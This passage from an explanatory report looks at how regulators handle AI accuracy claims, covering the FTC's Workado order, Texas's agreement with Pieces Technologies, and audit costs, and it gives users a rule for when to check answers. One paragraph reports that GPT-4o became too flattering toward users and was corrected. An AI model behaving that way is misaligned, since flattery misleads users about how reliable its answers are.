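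The case ended in a settlement, which the FTC made final on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters for AI products because a test done before an update may no longer describe the product. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim.

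It isn't clear how much evidence would be enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), writes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested its model.

### Pieces Technologies and the FTC's 2026 inquiry

In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises and drafts clinical notes in hospitals. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Texas called this "likely inaccurate", but doesn't seem to have published its own measured rate.

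Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. Healthcare Dive reports that the company described the agreement as an assurance of voluntary compliance, not a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years, though according to a company statement in the HIPAA Journal, Texas can end it after one year if Pieces asks. Its terms cover the products' known limitations and misuses that could make inaccurate outputs more likely.

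A rate this low is very hard to verify. Experts would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would also need to know how "severe" was defined and whether the rate was per note or per statement.

Both cases began with a number in an advertisement, but a developer who makes a chatbot sound more certain may never publish such a number. The complaint against Workado also covers claims made "by implication". The FTC might therefore argue that a label such as "high confidence" implies a claim about accuracy, though neither case tested that argument.

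In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency asked mainly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also asked for marketing materials, so accuracy claims could come up. Public reports don't suggest these claims are a focus of the inquiry.

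### The developers' objections

Developers can reasonably object that these tests cost too much. One reason the EU itself gave for changing the AI Act was that compliance was more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards were late.

The cost of having people judge answers varies greatly with the subject. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct verdict, so 500 verdicts would cost at most $1,500 at that rate. But doctors spending ten minutes on each of 500 medical answers would need about 83 hours. A developer could save money by grading accuracy automatically after every update and paying people to judge answers only when the style or interface has changed noticeably.

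Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A detailed description of the reward signals might help competitors or people trying to manipulate the feedback. Error counts and acceptance rates reveal much less, so a developer could publish those and show the rest to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

EU law will require some sharing of this kind, from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as Articles 13 to 15. If one company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. Providers are exempt if they clearly specified that others must not make this change. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule.

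Frequent updates are a bigger problem, because waiting for an audit could delay an urgent fix. When OpenAI noticed that GPT-4o had become too flattering, it changed the model's standing instructions the same night. A ban on untested changes would have kept the worse version online longer. A sensible policy would allow emergency changes but require the developer to record and test them soon afterwards.

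Developers can point out that clear, friendly answers help people accept correct advice, and that penalising every rise in approval would discourage such improvements. An audit avoids this by measuring separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A developer whose new style helps people can then use the results to show it.

### What users can base their trust on

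Most users will never see an audit. An independent error rate for the current version, measured on questions like their own, is a better basis for trust than other people's approval, which doesn't measure how often the system is wrong. Users still have to decide which answers to check, because an error rate doesn't identify the wrong ones.

One way to decide is to compare the cost of checking with the expected cost of a mistake. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking it, checking is worthwhile when

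p·L > c

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and checking an answer takes $5 worth of the user's time and would catch any mistake. If a mistake would cost the user $200, the expected loss is $10 and they should check. If it would cost $20, the expected loss is $1 and checking isn't worth it. How sure the answer sounds should affect the decision only if tests have shown that the system sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

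If a system has no published error rate, users can test it on questions they already know the answers to, but a small test proves little. A system that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have an error rate as high as 14% on similar questions, and the rate may be higher on subjects the user doesn't know.
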